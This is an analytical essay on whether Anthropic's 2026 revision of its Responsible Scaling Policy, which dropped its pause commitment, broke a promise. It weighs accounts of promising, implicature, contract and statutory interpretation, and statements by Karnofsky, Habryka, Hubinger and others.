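The critics' idea of a promise is close to that of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that promises bind because they give people assurance. Suppose Ana wants to be sure that Ben will do something. Ben knows this, sets out to assure her that he will, and succeeds, and each knows that the other knows all this. Ben must do it unless Ana releases him or he has some special justification for not doing it. This is true even if Ben never said "I promise", and Scanlon denied that the obligation depends on a social convention of promising. If Scanlon was right, it matters little whether Anthropic called its statement a promise, a commitment or a policy.

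This account helps the critics in two ways. First, only the person who received the assurance can release the person who gave it. Ben cannot free himself by announcing that he has changed his mind, and an amendment that Anthropic's own board approves looks rather like such an announcement. Second, Ben lets Ana down even if she made no plans around his word and lost nothing, so the critics could show that Anthropic broke a promise without finding anyone it harmed.

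However, whether Ben breaks his word depends on what he assured Ana of. If he said "I'll do it unless I change my mind, and I'll tell you if I do", he can change his mind and still keep his word by telling her. Anthropic's defenders can say that its assurance always had this form, because the document included the amendment procedure from the beginning. On Scanlon's account, assurances bind, but we still have to work out what a particular speaker conveyed.

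Paul Grice's "Logic and Conversation" (1975) bears on that question because it explains how people routinely convey more than their words literally mean. A listener assumes that a speaker is being cooperative, which includes being truthful, relevant and as informative as the conversation requires. When the literal words fall short of this, the listener works out what else the speaker must have meant. In Grice's well-known example, a teacher who is asked for a reference for a philosophy job praises the candidate's English and attendance and adds nothing else. The reader concludes that the candidate is no good at philosophy, although the teacher has not written it. Grice called a meaning conveyed in this way an implicature.

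Suppose someone asks an Anthropic employee when the company would pause, and the employee recites the pause commitment. If the employee thinks the leadership would probably amend the rule before accepting a costly pause, that is the most useful thing the questioner could learn. By leaving it out, the employee implies that the text is a good guide to what the company will do. The employee implies this even if every word of the answer is accurate and they have never thought about amendments.

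A speaker can cancel an implicature by adding a few words. Habryka drafted what he thought Anthropic's staff should have said: the RSP does not commit Anthropic to anything, the company currently intends to follow it, and this depends heavily on whether other developers do the same. In his version, Anthropic would promise only to announce any changes and route them through the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Habryka says the employees he spoke to told him nothing like this, and at most said that the company would revise the policy as it learned what an effective one looked like.

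The published document did not fully cancel the implicature. On the first page of version 1.0, Anthropic gave fair notice of changes by calling its framework a public commitment that "will evolve over time". But in the same sentence the company said it sought "clear expectations and accountability", and later in the document it described most updates as incremental. A reader of all these statements would expect the details to change and the central commitment to stay, which is how aysja understood it.

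The critics' case is weaker for the period after October 2024, when the policy contained the clause on competitors. Mowshowitz answers that the clause read like an emergency provision, and that Anthropic had never suggested it would hold back only if everyone relevant signed on. That is a fair description of the wording. But the policy that employees were explaining in 2025 openly included an exception, so listeners had less reason to take the commitment as unconditional.

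### Hearing what one wants to hear

Alternatively, people may have heard a promise because they wanted one. Those who worried about AI, and who had friends at Anthropic or wanted to work there, had reason to hope that the company had bound itself. Thomas was sceptical of claims about what effective altruists (members of a movement concerned with doing the most good, many of whom work on AI risk) believed Anthropic had committed to "in perpetuity no matter what". He also said that the early versions of the RSP had ambiguities "you could drive a truck through". Ambiguity lets readers find what they hope for, and some readers in 2023 took the same policy for an excuse to keep scaling.

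Ambiguity also gives the explanations more influence, since people who can't settle a question from the document will ask the staff. Grice's account helps separate what a speaker conveyed from what a listener hoped. A listener can work out an implicature from the words, the question and what both sides know, so even someone with no wish to believe it should be able to work it out. Habryka's testimony is useful here because he was hostile. He did not expect Anthropic to keep its security standards, but he still reports that employees told him the commitment was firm. However, he was recalling private conversations after the dispute had begun, and his testimony doesn't settle whether such conversations can bind a company at all.

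Even if employees gave only a misleading impression, that would not fully excuse Anthropic. Scanlon also described weaker duties that apply even without a promise. People should take care not to create reasonable but false expectations when others stand to lose a lot by acting on them, and anyone who has created such an expectation must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss, though a timely warning may be enough.

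Anthropic's timing looks poor by this standard. Thomas says early discussion of something like version 3.0 was widely accessible to staff in January 2025, and Karnofsky started pushing for the change that February. Yet the version of the policy Anthropic issued in May 2025 still opened by restating the 2023 commitment. In the company's defence, the change was still under discussion then, and Mowshowitz had confirmation that the board had approved the changes only very recently. But someone who joined in the summer of 2025 because of that opening sentence would have wanted to know about the proposal.

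### A bet on whether Anthropic would pause

Habryka and Hubinger left a record of what people expected at the time. In 2023, after they had argued over whether the RSP's security requirements could force a pause, Habryka opened a question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. The question was whether Anthropic's RSP security commitments, as of October 28, 2023, would cause the company to pause scaling for at least one month. He and Hubinger would settle the answer by agreement once Anthropic reached ASL-4, or once neither thought the answer was likely to change. If they disagreed, Habryka would ask five other people in turn, including Karnofsky.

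During the early debate, a critic of the RSP cited a market in which traders put the chance of a pause at 35%, and wrote that the figure had shifted their view somewhat. The market was at 21% in February 2025 and 11% that October. According to Mowshowitz, it was at about 0% by 1 April 2026.

Mowshowitz counts this against Hubinger, who had thought there was a reasonable chance of a pause. It is weaker evidence about whether Anthropic broke a promise. The company could have avoided a pause by meeting its security standard in time, and it says it met the ASL-3 standard in May 2025. Traders may also have believed the commitment was firm but expected nothing to trigger it.

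The comments on the market are more revealing than its price. Someone asked what would happen if Anthropic replaced its security commitments with new ones. Habryka replied that he would resolve the question as "No" unless the new ones were roughly as strong or stronger, because the old commitments would then not have mattered. In 2026 he cited the market as evidence that he and Hubinger had been discussing what Anthropic would really do, since it contained no exemption for a change of policy. The rule supports him on that, but it also shows that at least some people had considered that Anthropic might weaken its commitments and allowed for this in their bets. Habryka can testify that employees gave assurances, but he was betting on "No" himself, and the assurances had not convinced him.

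### Who relied on it

Karnofsky politely challenged aysja on the claims about broken promises. He guessed that there was at least some truth in them, but he was surprised by how few "tangible specifics" he had seen about who had promised what and who had made important plans because of it. Mostly he had seen the one quotation from Hubinger, who said critics were mischaracterising it. He could not recall encountering anything of the kind firsthand, though he noted he had been at Anthropic for only about a year.

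He was asking both who promised what and who stood to lose. The critics have some evidence of who promised what in Hubinger's public comments, Habryka's recollections and Thomas's admission. On Scanlon's account, that could be enough to show a broken promise, because a promise can be broken without anyone suffering a loss. But the critics chose to say that people had relied on the commitment, and the weaker duty to prevent losses applies only if someone stood to lose. They have much less evidence of that.

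The best reply to Karnofsky came indirectly from his colleague Thomas, who was responding to Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance. Ó hÉigeartaigh alleged that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. He also thought it plausible, but could not confirm, that the company had used them to attract investors. Thomas conceded that the RSP "definitely played some role" in recruitment and regretted any part he had in that, though he recalled being fairly open about thinking unilateral pauses unlikely. He rejected the claim about regulation, saying the intention had been to show that if-then rules worked and so make it easier to write them into law. He declined to discuss fundraising.

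Thomas also said that talk of not pushing the frontier had mattered much more to recruits than the RSP. Some of the critics' evidence concerns that earlier assurance. Employees spoke to Bloom in 2022, before the RSP existed. Mowshowitz is also writing about the frontier when he says Anthropic knew people were making major life decisions because of what they had heard and did nothing to correct them. This evidence may show that Anthropic habitually left convenient impressions uncorrected, but it can't show that anyone relied on the pause commitment.

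Habryka did describe a less personal kind of reliance on the RSP itself. He said he often met people who wanted America to beat China to powerful AI, and he would warn them that China could simply steal the models. They would answer that this couldn't be right, because Anthropic had committed to being secure against such theft. He thinks this false confidence led to bad strategic choices. Another commenter, who had discussed AI security with many funders and policy researchers, replied that nobody in those discussions had ever mentioned the RSP. Habryka then explained that he meant AI safety researchers and leaders in effective altruism, not security specialists. He didn't name anyone or identify a particular decision.

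The clearest written case suggests the opposite. An Anthropic employee had published a list of things that would make him resign, including a severe or wilful violation of the RSP, or misleading the public about it. When another commenter asked him about version 3.0, he said it was not a violation, because updating a policy and violating it are completely different actions. The commenter thought most people had understood Anthropic to mean "we won't do this", without adding "unless we publicly change our mind first", and that the company could easily have cleared up the confusion.

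Strong evidence of reliance would be a record from before February 2026 showing that an identifiable person was told Anthropic would pause and gave something up because of it. Emails would count if they showed a job candidate asking a recruiter whether the commitment was firm, being told yes, and turning down another job as a result. So would a funder's memo that gave the RSP as the reason for supporting Anthropic's approach over a campaign for regulation. The evidence would be stronger if whoever gave the assurance knew what depended on it. The critics have not made any such evidence public.

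That is weaker evidence against them than it may seem. People who took jobs at Anthropic because of the RSP have had little reason to publish their correspondence, and many would struggle to show a financial loss, since the company's success has made some of its employees very rich. Their complaint would be that they had spent years helping to build something they would otherwise have refused to work on. People can also rely on a policy by not acting, as when a critic drops an objection or an official puts off a rule, and they seldom record what they decided not to do. Anthropic is better placed than its critics to find out whether people relied on what it said, because it has its recruiting messages and knows what its staff told candidates who asked about pausing.

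## The view that the published text alone governs

On this view, one should read the policy document and set the commentary aside. The worry behind it is that if private messages could change what a public safety policy meant, nobody outside the company could know what the policy was. A stranger would have only version 1.0 of the RSP, a job candidate would also have whatever a recruiter had told her, and the company would owe them different things. In the dispute over version 3.0, Hubinger comes closest to holding this view.

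### The case for the document

Anthropic said in its launch post that its board had formally approved the RSP and would have to approve any change. An employee's remark at an event had no such approval. If such remarks could add terms to the policy, any employee could change it without the board, which even the chief executive could not do. The launch post has a better claim to authority, but in it Anthropic referred readers to the full document for its procedures.

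The published text is also the same for every reader, and it has a version number, which staff explanations lack. When Anthropic replaced version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, nobody marked which of the staff's old comments still applied.

Informal remarks are also easy to quote selectively. Someone who wants a firm promise from the autumn of 2023 can quote Hubinger on pauses, and someone who wants a loose one can quote METR's suggestion that developers leave themselves some flexibility in case others rushed ahead. METR made that suggestion in the same introduction where it wrote of halting development. Both quotations are genuine, and most of what staff said that autumn was never written down.

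An exchange from October 2023 shows how even an accurate quotation can mislead. Hubinger had quoted the bold sentence about pausing, and a reader pointed out that its "and/or" might let Anthropic delay a release while it kept scaling. Hubinger replied that training and deployment had separate conditions, and that only someone who had read his quotations and not the document could have missed this. He was right about version 1.0. Another participant noticed that Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 but had not committed to any particular protections at that level, so it could keep its promise by publishing a definition with little in it. That participant, relying on the document, expected less of Anthropic than people who relied on its staff.

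### Hubinger's defence and Habryka's answer

Hubinger's 2026 defence has some merit. He said he had only described the text, not predicted that it would stay the same. Similarly, a lawyer who tells a client the current tax rate isn't promising that parliament won't change it.

Besides drawing his privacy-policy analogy, Habryka answered that the policy had never made clear when Anthropic would pause. He said a pause ultimately depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea, because they would change the policy if they didn't. He argued that a company has not made a commitment if it can change the terms at any time, and added that people had raised this worry at the time.

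The 2023 thread gives Hubinger some support. Habryka's main objection was that the security requirements were a checklist Anthropic could complete whenever it liked, so they would never force it to stop. That is a complaint about how demanding the rule was, and Hubinger answered that the security had to come before the model. But he also insisted that Anthropic had "already committed to a scaling pause under certain circumstances", which Habryka thought was barely true literally and misleading in what it suggested.

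The philosopher Robert Long thought he and Hubinger were disagreeing about the word "commitment". In an exchange reproduced in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Long said that if Hubinger calls RSPs commitments, Hubinger should either have fought the change or now admit that "we decided to break our commitment". Setting the commentary aside doesn't avoid this disagreement, because Anthropic wrote "we commit to pause" in bold type in the document itself.

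Hubinger's further defence was that people should now expect less from RSPs, because his account of how they would help had always depended on governments turning them into regulation. *RSPs are pauses done right* supports this. It proposed that companies first commit to stop at certain capabilities, and that governments then use those policies as a basis for "hard regulation". But someone who reads only the policy can't use this defence, since Anthropic did not make the pause in version 1.0 depend on what governments did.

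### The parol evidence rule

Courts meet a similar problem when one party to a written contract says that the other promised something more in conversation. Under the parol evidence rule, once the parties have put their agreement into a final and complete document, neither may use earlier or simultaneous statements, including letters and drafts, to contradict it or add to it. The Commercial Division Blog (2015), which covers New York business cases, quotes a court as saying that the rule protects commerce from fraudulent claims, perjury, "infirmity of memory" and juries that misjudge the evidence. The point about memory applies to Habryka's testimony, since he was recalling conversations spread over several years and could honestly misremember some of the details.

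The rule has exceptions that let a party use outside evidence to show fraud or a mistake, to show that the document was never meant to be complete, or to explain ambiguous words. Courts differ on how to tell whether words are ambiguous. In New York the judge decides this from the document alone, so a party can't use outside evidence to make a clear contract ambiguous. In a 1990 case, a buyer of land argued that a clause letting either side cancel the sale was really meant to protect the buyer. New York's highest court found the clause clear and refused to consider the buyer's outside evidence.

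California's courts consider evidence of what the parties meant before deciding whether a contract's words are plain. Traynor (1968), in *Pacific Gas & E. Co. v. G. W. Thomas Drayage etc. Co*, considered a contractor that had damaged a power company's turbine while replacing its cover. The contractor had agreed to pay for any injury to property, but it wanted to prove that both sides had meant other people's property. The trial judge thought the words too plain to allow this. Traynor held that a judge must consider such evidence if it supports a meaning the words can reasonably bear. Many judges dislike this rule. Klass (2016), in *On Plain Meaning and Pacific Gas*, quotes Judge Alex Kozinski's complaint that the decision "casts a long shadow of uncertainty over all transactions" under California law, because even experienced parties with good lawyers can't write a contract clear enough to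 avoid a lawsuit.

The parol evidence rule fits a safety policy only loosely. It applies when two parties have both accepted a document as final, and the public neither negotiated nor signed the RSP. Companies often add a clause to their contracts stating that the document is the whole agreement, but Anthropic included no such clause among the procedural commitments in version 1.0. The rule also excludes only what people said before or at signing, while Hubinger's post and Amodei's summit speech came weeks after the policy. Finally, the rule has an exception for fraud, so a company that lied about a document can't use the rule to exclude evidence of the lie.

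### Scalia's case against legislative history

A policy that one body adopts for everyone looks more like a statute. When American judges are unsure what a statute means, they sometimes turn to its legislative history, the committee reports and speeches that legislators produced while passing it. Antonin Scalia, a Supreme Court justice from 1986 to 2016, argued against this in *A Matter of Interpretation* (1997). He wrote that legislators vote on the text and not on the reports, which many of them never read, and that hundreds of people rarely share one intention about a disputed detail. He also thought that if judges rely on such material, staff and lobbyists will produce it to influence them. In a 1993 opinion he repeated another judge's comparison of using legislative history to entering a crowded cocktail party and "looking over the heads of the guests for one's friends", meaning that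 judges can pick out the passages that support them.

The joke applies well to three years of forum comments and podcasts. The argument about intentions is weaker for a company's policy, because the company's leadership can approve both the policy and the announcement and make sure they agree. The argument about incentives supports both sides. Employees may try to strengthen a policy by describing it generously if explanations count. But if explanations never count, a company can put its most attractive promises in the announcement, where they don't bind it, and its qualifications in the document, which fewer people read.

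The usual reply to Scalia is that nobody can read a text without its context. *Admitting extrinsic evidence in California*, in the Daily Journal, quotes Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's 1918 remark that a word "is not a crystal, transparent and unchanged". Scalia agreed that context matters, and pointed out that someone who asks whether you use a cane wants to know if you walk with one, not if you have your grandfather's on display in the hall. He wanted judges to rely on context that any competent reader would share and to ignore what the authors privately had in mind. By that standard, a launch post published the same day as the policy might count as context, but a conversation at a party would not.

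### When the text is stricter than the commentary

Reading only the text doesn't always favour the company. A reader who ignored every explanation from 2023 would still have the commitment on pausing, which is in the bold sentence in version 1.0. The launch post and the response to the British government repeated that commitment, so the text and the official explanations largely agree on it.

Relying only on the published text would hurt Anthropic's defenders more than its critics. They could not read METR's suggestion about flexibility into version 1.0, because Anthropic wrote its own, much narrower exception. They also could not use the sentence "We have always intended for our RSP to be a living document" from version 3.4, because it explains Anthropic's 2023 intentions after the fact, even though it appears in a formal text. They would have to rely on what Anthropic wrote in 2023 about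 amendments.

### What the amendment clause did to the commitment

The pause commitment and the amendment clause, read together, have two possible meanings. On the amend-first reading, Anthropic promised to pause unless it first changed the rule by the proper procedure. On the limited-reasons reading, it promised to pause, and to change the rule only for reasons consistent with that commitment.

Suppose that in early 2024 a model triggers the ASL-3 tests on a Monday, when the required security is still a year away. Anthropic stops training. On Thursday its board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, approves and publishes a lower security standard, and on Friday training resumes. Anthropic has kept its promise on the amend-first reading, but on the limited-reasons reading that depends on why the board acted. If new research showed that a stolen model would be less dangerous than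 feared, the change is legitimate. If the board just found a year's delay too expensive, Anthropic has broken its promise, even though it followed the procedure.

The clause's wording favours the amend-first reading. In version 1.0, Anthropic set out who had to approve an update and when to record it, but did not limit the reasons for making one. It also warned that its procedural commitments "might be modified or strengthened", which implies that some changes would not strengthen them. Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic broke its promises, concedes that the company technically reserved the right to do what it did.

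The rest of the document supports the limited-reasons reading. Elsewhere in version 1.0, Anthropic said its formal process was for modifying the safety levels "in response to new information", and that it would update the policy "as we learn more". The amendment clause itself includes an exception for extreme emergencies, which would have had little point if the board could loosen the restrictions just as much without one.

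Judges often reason this way. In a 2005 ruling published on the New York Courts website, a judge had to decide whether the "premises" in a contract included the land and buildings or only the interior space. One provision banned signs on the land and the outside of the building but allowed them on the entrance doors to the premises. The judge concluded that "premises" meant the interior, because otherwise there would have been no need to distinguish the premises from the land and the outside of the building.

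Anthropic's instructions for a pause also support the reading that the policy could be updated only for limited reasons. They included reasons for an update, such as replacing over-cautious tests or defining the next level, but ending a pause because it was expensive was not one of them. That reading is therefore the better one for the invented case.

The February 2026 rewrite is harder to judge because Anthropic was changing the rules in advance, for capabilities it expected to reach later, rather than trying to end a pause. Anthropic could say it had learned a good deal since 2023, including that regulation was unlikely and that one company could not achieve the highest levels of security alone. A critic could answer that the clause mentions learning about "model safety features or unexpected capabilities", not about politics or competition, and that Anthropic had refused to treat rivals'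 models as an excuse. The critic's reading of version 1.0 is more convincing.

By then, however, version 2.2 was in force. Anthropic had attached the clause on competitors to that version's amendment procedure as a footnote, which named competition as a possible reason for lowering its safeguards. But the clause applied only if a rival was at or near a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, and Anthropic said the situation it gave as its reason for the rewrite had "not yet arisen". Someone who favours the limited-reasons reading also has to say which version's commitment sets the limit. If an amendment only has to be consistent with the version it replaces, a company can remove almost any commitment in two steps, by adding an exception and later widening it.

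The amend-first reading has its own difficulty, because contract law treats a promise to do something unless one decides not to as illusory and not binding. But a right to make changes does not always make a promise illusory. In 2002 the Supreme Court of Texas considered an arbitration programme that Halliburton, an oil services company, had imposed on its workers while keeping the right to change or end it. The court held that Halliburton's promise was not illusory, because changes could not affect disputes the company already knew about and ending the programme required ten days' notice.

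By analogy, the amend-first reading leaves Anthropic with a real but small obligation to follow its rule until it announces a new one. How much this obligation matters depends on how much notice Anthropic gives. In versions 1.0 and 2.2, Anthropic promised to publish changes before they took effect. Under version 3.4, it may publish them on the day they take effect, so outsiders may have no time to object.

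### Who decides that the words are ambiguous

Each reading fits some of the words, so even someone who wants to rely on the text alone has a reason to look at outside evidence. That evidence modestly supports the limited-reasons reading. Anthropic did not discuss reasons for amendments when it mentioned board approval in the launch post. But the employees Habryka spoke to said the policy would be amended because the company would be learning what worked, which is a kind of reason the limited-reasons reading permits.

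Whether a court admits that evidence depends on who decides if the clause is ambiguous. A strict New York judge might say that Anthropic's silence about reasons leaves nothing to interpret, and adopt the amend-first reading. A California judge would hear from the employees before deciding whether the clause is ambiguous. A company can also benefit from calling its own text ambiguous, as OpenAI did when critics accused it of breaking its framework.

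No court resolves ambiguities in a voluntary policy, and Anthropic has largely given itself that job. In version 1.0, it made its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, responsible for seeing that it met its commitments, but did not mention any power to interpret them. In version 2.2, it wrote that where the policy was "unintentionally ambiguous", it would follow the judgement of its chief executive or the officer, and would aim to clarify the wording in the next update. Under version 3.4, the officer still makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation". This is practical because somebody has to decide whether a training run can continue, but outsiders needn't accept a decision about what Anthropic will do as an account of what the words meant. When doubt remains about the meaning of a contract, courts often resolve it against whoever drafted the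 contract.

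## The view that the authors' purpose governs and allows revision

When the wording of a rule leaves its limits open, readers can ask what the rule was for. American courts have sometimes read statutes this way. In 1885 Congress banned bringing in foreigners under contract to perform "labor or service of any kind", and a New York church then hired an English clergyman. The Supreme Court ruled for the church in 1892. It conceded that the hiring fell within the letter of the law but concluded, partly from a committee report, that Congress had only wanted to stop employers importing cheap manual labour. Scalia used the case as an example of how judges should not interpret statutes.

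Holden Karnofsky's defence of version 3.0 resembles the church's. He holds that getting one company to stop on its own was not a main purpose of responsible scaling policies, and that Anthropic was right to change a policy that had begun to work against its purposes. He made this case in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and earlier in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in July 2025 and released on 30 October, four months before version 3.0.

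He knows the history well because in 2023 he worked with METR and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to develop the idea and pitch it to companies. But *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that he was not at Anthropic when it made its commitments. He began advising the company about a year later and joined full-time in January 2025. He also has a large financial stake in Anthropic because his wife is its president and a co-founder.

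### Three goals, and a pause that was not one of them

Karnofsky's first goal was to put pressure on developers. A company that had publicly called a model unsafe to train without certain protections would work hard to have them ready, since falling short would be embarrassing. His second was to give regulators something to build on. Governments would find it easier to require a protection that large developers already used or had publicly called necessary. He hoped the companies' practices would be the minimum if political will was strong, but they might be the best anyone could get if it was weak. His third goal was more agreement about the risks, which meant connecting tests of dangerous abilities to particular ways of causing harm.

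He argues that neither the pressure nor the help to regulators depended on ironclad commitments. He lists a substantial voluntary pause separately, as "not a core goal". He thought it just about possible that such policies would make a few developers with a long lead slow down, but his hopes never depended on it.

He was blunter in the 80,000 Hours interview, where he said that many people had taken these policies as promises to stop regardless of what everyone else was doing, and "that was never the intent". Shortly afterwards he made a weaker claim, that he and METR had not intended a unilateral pause to be "the central theory". That is consistent with the pause having been a real part of the plan.

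A rule can require something its authors hope will never happen. A bank that lends against a house would rather be repaid than take the house, but it can still take the house if the borrower stops paying. Anthropic could likewise have promised to pause to make itself build safeguards on time, and it would still have had to pause if it failed. So even if Karnofsky is right about the goals, it doesn't follow that the commitment was soft, since the threat of a pause may have created the pressure to build the safeguards.

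Karnofsky doubts that the threat of a pause had much effect. In his experience, the pressure came mostly from everyone at Anthropic knowing that the leadership had publicly adopted a goal, so anyone who endangered it met resistance. His best example is the company's filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, which needed cooperation from departments that had other priorities. He also said in the interview that right after Anthropic adopted the RSP, the security team told the company it could not comply without more staff, and got them. These examples show that the policy changed what Anthropic did, but not whether it would have done so without the threat of a pause. He calls it "very much an open question" whether the new public goals, which carry no such threat, will be as powerful.

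### Why he wanted the policy changed

Karnofsky thinks the pressure did harm at the higher safety levels. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that within two years a model would cross thresholds that people generally took to require protection against state-backed hackers. He saw no plausible way to have that protection in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be the same. Staff could gamble on long shots, or make ordinary improvements and hope the requirement didn't apply soon. He compares this to running five kilometres, where trying to beat your own record makes you faster than trying to beat the world record.

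Karnofsky also worried about whether the company could be honest with itself. Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it hadn't, though he doesn't believe the company made any unreasonable calls. The commenter aysja concluded instead that a company under such pressure should not be trusted to govern itself, and that Anthropic had relieved the pressure by removing the consequence. Karnofsky replied that he meant psychological pressure, not pressure from executives, and that people often feel it when they might have to admit a mistake.

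This is a serious argument that the old rule was bad, but it doesn't help to show that the rule was weaker than outsiders believed. If Anthropic's staff had all understood that the company could carry on whenever its rivals did, it is hard to see why declaring that a threshold had been crossed would have seemed so dangerous.

### The first policy as a draft

Karnofsky says he always thought of the original RSP as a "v1". In the interview he compared such policies to products, which companies release imperfect and then improve. He and METR had encouraged developers to treat their policies this way, since a company that waited until it was sure it could keep a policy forever would publish nothing, or something very vague. The company would keep the right to change its policy, but it would have to involve the board, be clear about the change, and have a good reason.

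That last condition brings him closer to the limited-reasons reading of the amendment clause. He does not think a company may change its policy for any reason it likes. In 2026 he wrote that "it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons", and he asked people to judge each revision on its merits without presuming that a looser commitment is a worse one.

But Karnofsky counts many more reasons as good, including some that have nothing to do with new evidence about the danger. He would let Anthropic lower a security standard because a pause would make the company lose its place at the frontier, where he thinks it does more to reduce risk. If the purpose is simply to reduce risk, it can justify almost any change, and the company proposing the change is usually the one that decides whether it helps. Karnofsky grants that flexible policies leave room for motivated reasoning. He replies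 that AI changes quickly, and a company can end up bound to a commitment that no longer makes anyone safer. Both problems are real, and which is worse depends largely on how far one trusts the company.

He also had to defend the size of the change. When aysja objected that dropping the pause was not a natural development of a living document, he replied that other projects he had worked on had become almost unrecognisable, and that in 2023 he would have predicted the same for RSPs. He may well have expected that, but Anthropic had told readers of version 1.0 to expect mostly incremental updates, and they could not have known that one of the idea's designers expected much larger changes.

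Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, and he wishes the original policy had not given that impression so strongly. In the interview he also conceded that many companies' policies "either state or have been interpreted as" committing them to unilateral pauses, and that some companies had made commitments they perhaps expected to keep but would not have kept. If a policy states such a commitment, readers who believed in it read the policy correctly.

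### Anthropic's account of what changed

Anthropic published its own explanation on the same day in February 2026, listing four hopes it had held for the RSP. Two closely match Karnofsky's, namely pressure inside the company and more agreement about risks. Anthropic had also hoped for a "race to the top", in which rivals would copy its policy and governments might later draw on it. It had expected that one company would find some of the later safeguards difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and had hoped that by then the world would see the danger and governments would help.

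Anthropic described the internal pressure in stronger terms than Karnofsky did. It had wanted the RSP to make it treat safeguards as "requirements for launching (and training) new models", not just as a goal it would be embarrassed to miss. It had also planned to put the safeguards in place itself when a model reached an important threshold, then use its evidence to persuade other companies and governments to follow.

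Anthropic judged that the first part had worked and the persuasion mostly had not. Its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Because the evidence was weak and regulation had little political support, Anthropic did not expect to get the help it would need at the higher levels.

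Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put more weight on rivals. He told TIME that it had not made sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* also reported the remark. This is a reason to change the policy only if the old one contained unilateral commitments.

Karnofsky, by contrast, wrote that the revision was mainly about correcting design flaws. He said it was not prompted by a realisation that regulation was unlikely, which he regarded as old news. In a footnote to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he noted the discrepancy himself, writing that people tend to have "different stories of 'what changed'" and that this is consistent with their having understood the goals differently when Anthropic adopted the original policy. He believes that both his account and the company's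 are honest.

They probably are, but the footnote is a problem for anyone who wants the authors' purpose to govern. If the people behind the RSP understood its goals differently from one another, they may not have had a single purpose to appeal to, and the company can't settle the matter by picking the account that best suits the revision.

The two accounts also differ on how much Anthropic gave up. On Anthropic's account, the company made a demanding commitment, circumstances turned out badly, and it decided to give the commitment up. If Karnofsky's stronger claim is right and nobody ever intended a unilateral pause, Anthropic gave up much less. The case for revising the policy doesn't need that claim, because one can accept Anthropic's account and still think the decision was wise.

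### Karnofsky's account against the 2023 record

The record supports Karnofsky on regulation. METR, which thanked him for help with the "framing and language" of its September 2023 introduction, described voluntary policies there as a testbed for later rules. It expected companies to work out the practical details and outsiders to demand higher standards than the companies had set themselves. Christiano, whom METR credited with much of the idea's design, wrote that October in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that "voluntary action by companies isn't enough".

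Karnofsky's writing from the time is similar. In *We're Not Ready*, also from October 2023, he said he was excited about RSPs partly because people who disagreed about the size of the risk could agree on pausing under certain conditions. With that wider consensus, he expected "an easier time getting well-designed, well-enforced regulation". When a commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quoted this against him, he answered that someone hoping for voluntary pauses would have stressed those instead of regulation. That is a fair reading of the passage. In a later paper for the Carnegie Endowment, he suggested wording that would let a company stop following its commitments if someone who wasn't following them was close to building more capable models. Habryka, who accuses Anthropic's staff of misleading him, says Karnofsky himself has been consistent.

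METR's escape clause also partly supports Karnofsky, because the designers publicly took rivals into account within a week of Anthropic's launch. But the conditions were demanding. A company could continue scaling only if it believed that the risks from others' scaling were unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would also have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that "their scaling is no longer safe". It was supposed to acknowledge that its own systems posed an immediate risk of catastrophe, and to keep working with governments on limits that would apply to every developer, including itself.

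In the interview, Karnofsky summarised this as a duty to be open and transparent about what was happening. His summary leaves out the hardest part, which is for a company to call its own work unsafe. A company can be open about its competitors and its safety tests without doing that. In 2026 he quoted the clause in full and said he would now tone it down. He had come to expect a long period in which a company could show neither that its models were safe nor that they were dangerous. Anthropic had been in that position with biological risks for over nine months.

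This is a good reason not to make a company declare an emergency it can't demonstrate. But the company could still be required to admit that it can't show its models are safe and is going ahead anyway. Anthropic's risk reports under version 3.0 serve a similar purpose. METR's clause would have made the admission more painful, and so harder to use as a routine excuse.

Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic needed to invoke an escape clause, and he didn't think this would have been obviously wrong. But he expected that announcing the exception would alarm nobody, and that other developers would learn they could scrap their commitments once these became inconvenient. He thought openly arguing for a revision in advance would set a better example.

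Other parts of METR's introduction fit his account poorly. For abilities that would need protections far beyond anything available, METR wrote that a policy "might commit to an indefinite pause". METR also softened the introduction a month after publishing it, so early readers had been given a firmer idea of what these policies were for. *ARC Evals*, a forum post, quotes the first version, which called for an RSP to be a strong and reliable signal that a developer "will in fact identify when it’s too dangerous to keep scaling" and react appropriately. After comments from readers, METR changed this on 26 October to say that an RSP should "ideally" be a signal of how likely the developer was to do so.

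Karnofsky's recollections differ most from the text of Anthropic's own policy. He wrote in 2026 that the company had "always had language in there" saying it might revise away key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. But Anthropic only introduced the clause on competitors in version 2.0, in October 2024. Version 1.0, which Anthropic wrote with METR's advice, had no such language about ordinary rivals. Karnofsky's recollections are good evidence of what the designers of RSPs in general wanted, but they can't add a condition to version 1.0 that Anthropic left out.

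### Purposes stated at launch and purposes reported later

When a company states a policy's purpose at launch, readers can take that purpose into account. If Anthropic had written in 2023 that its main aim was to prepare the ground for regulation, and that it would reconsider pausing if regulation didn't come, a job candidate could have asked what would happen in that case. A purpose reported three years later may be just as sincere, but nobody could have used it to decide how far to rely on the policy. It is also harder to check, because people tend to remember their past aims in light of what they have learned since. In the church case, the judges relied on a committee report from the time of the law, not on a congressman's memory of what he had wanted seven years earlier.

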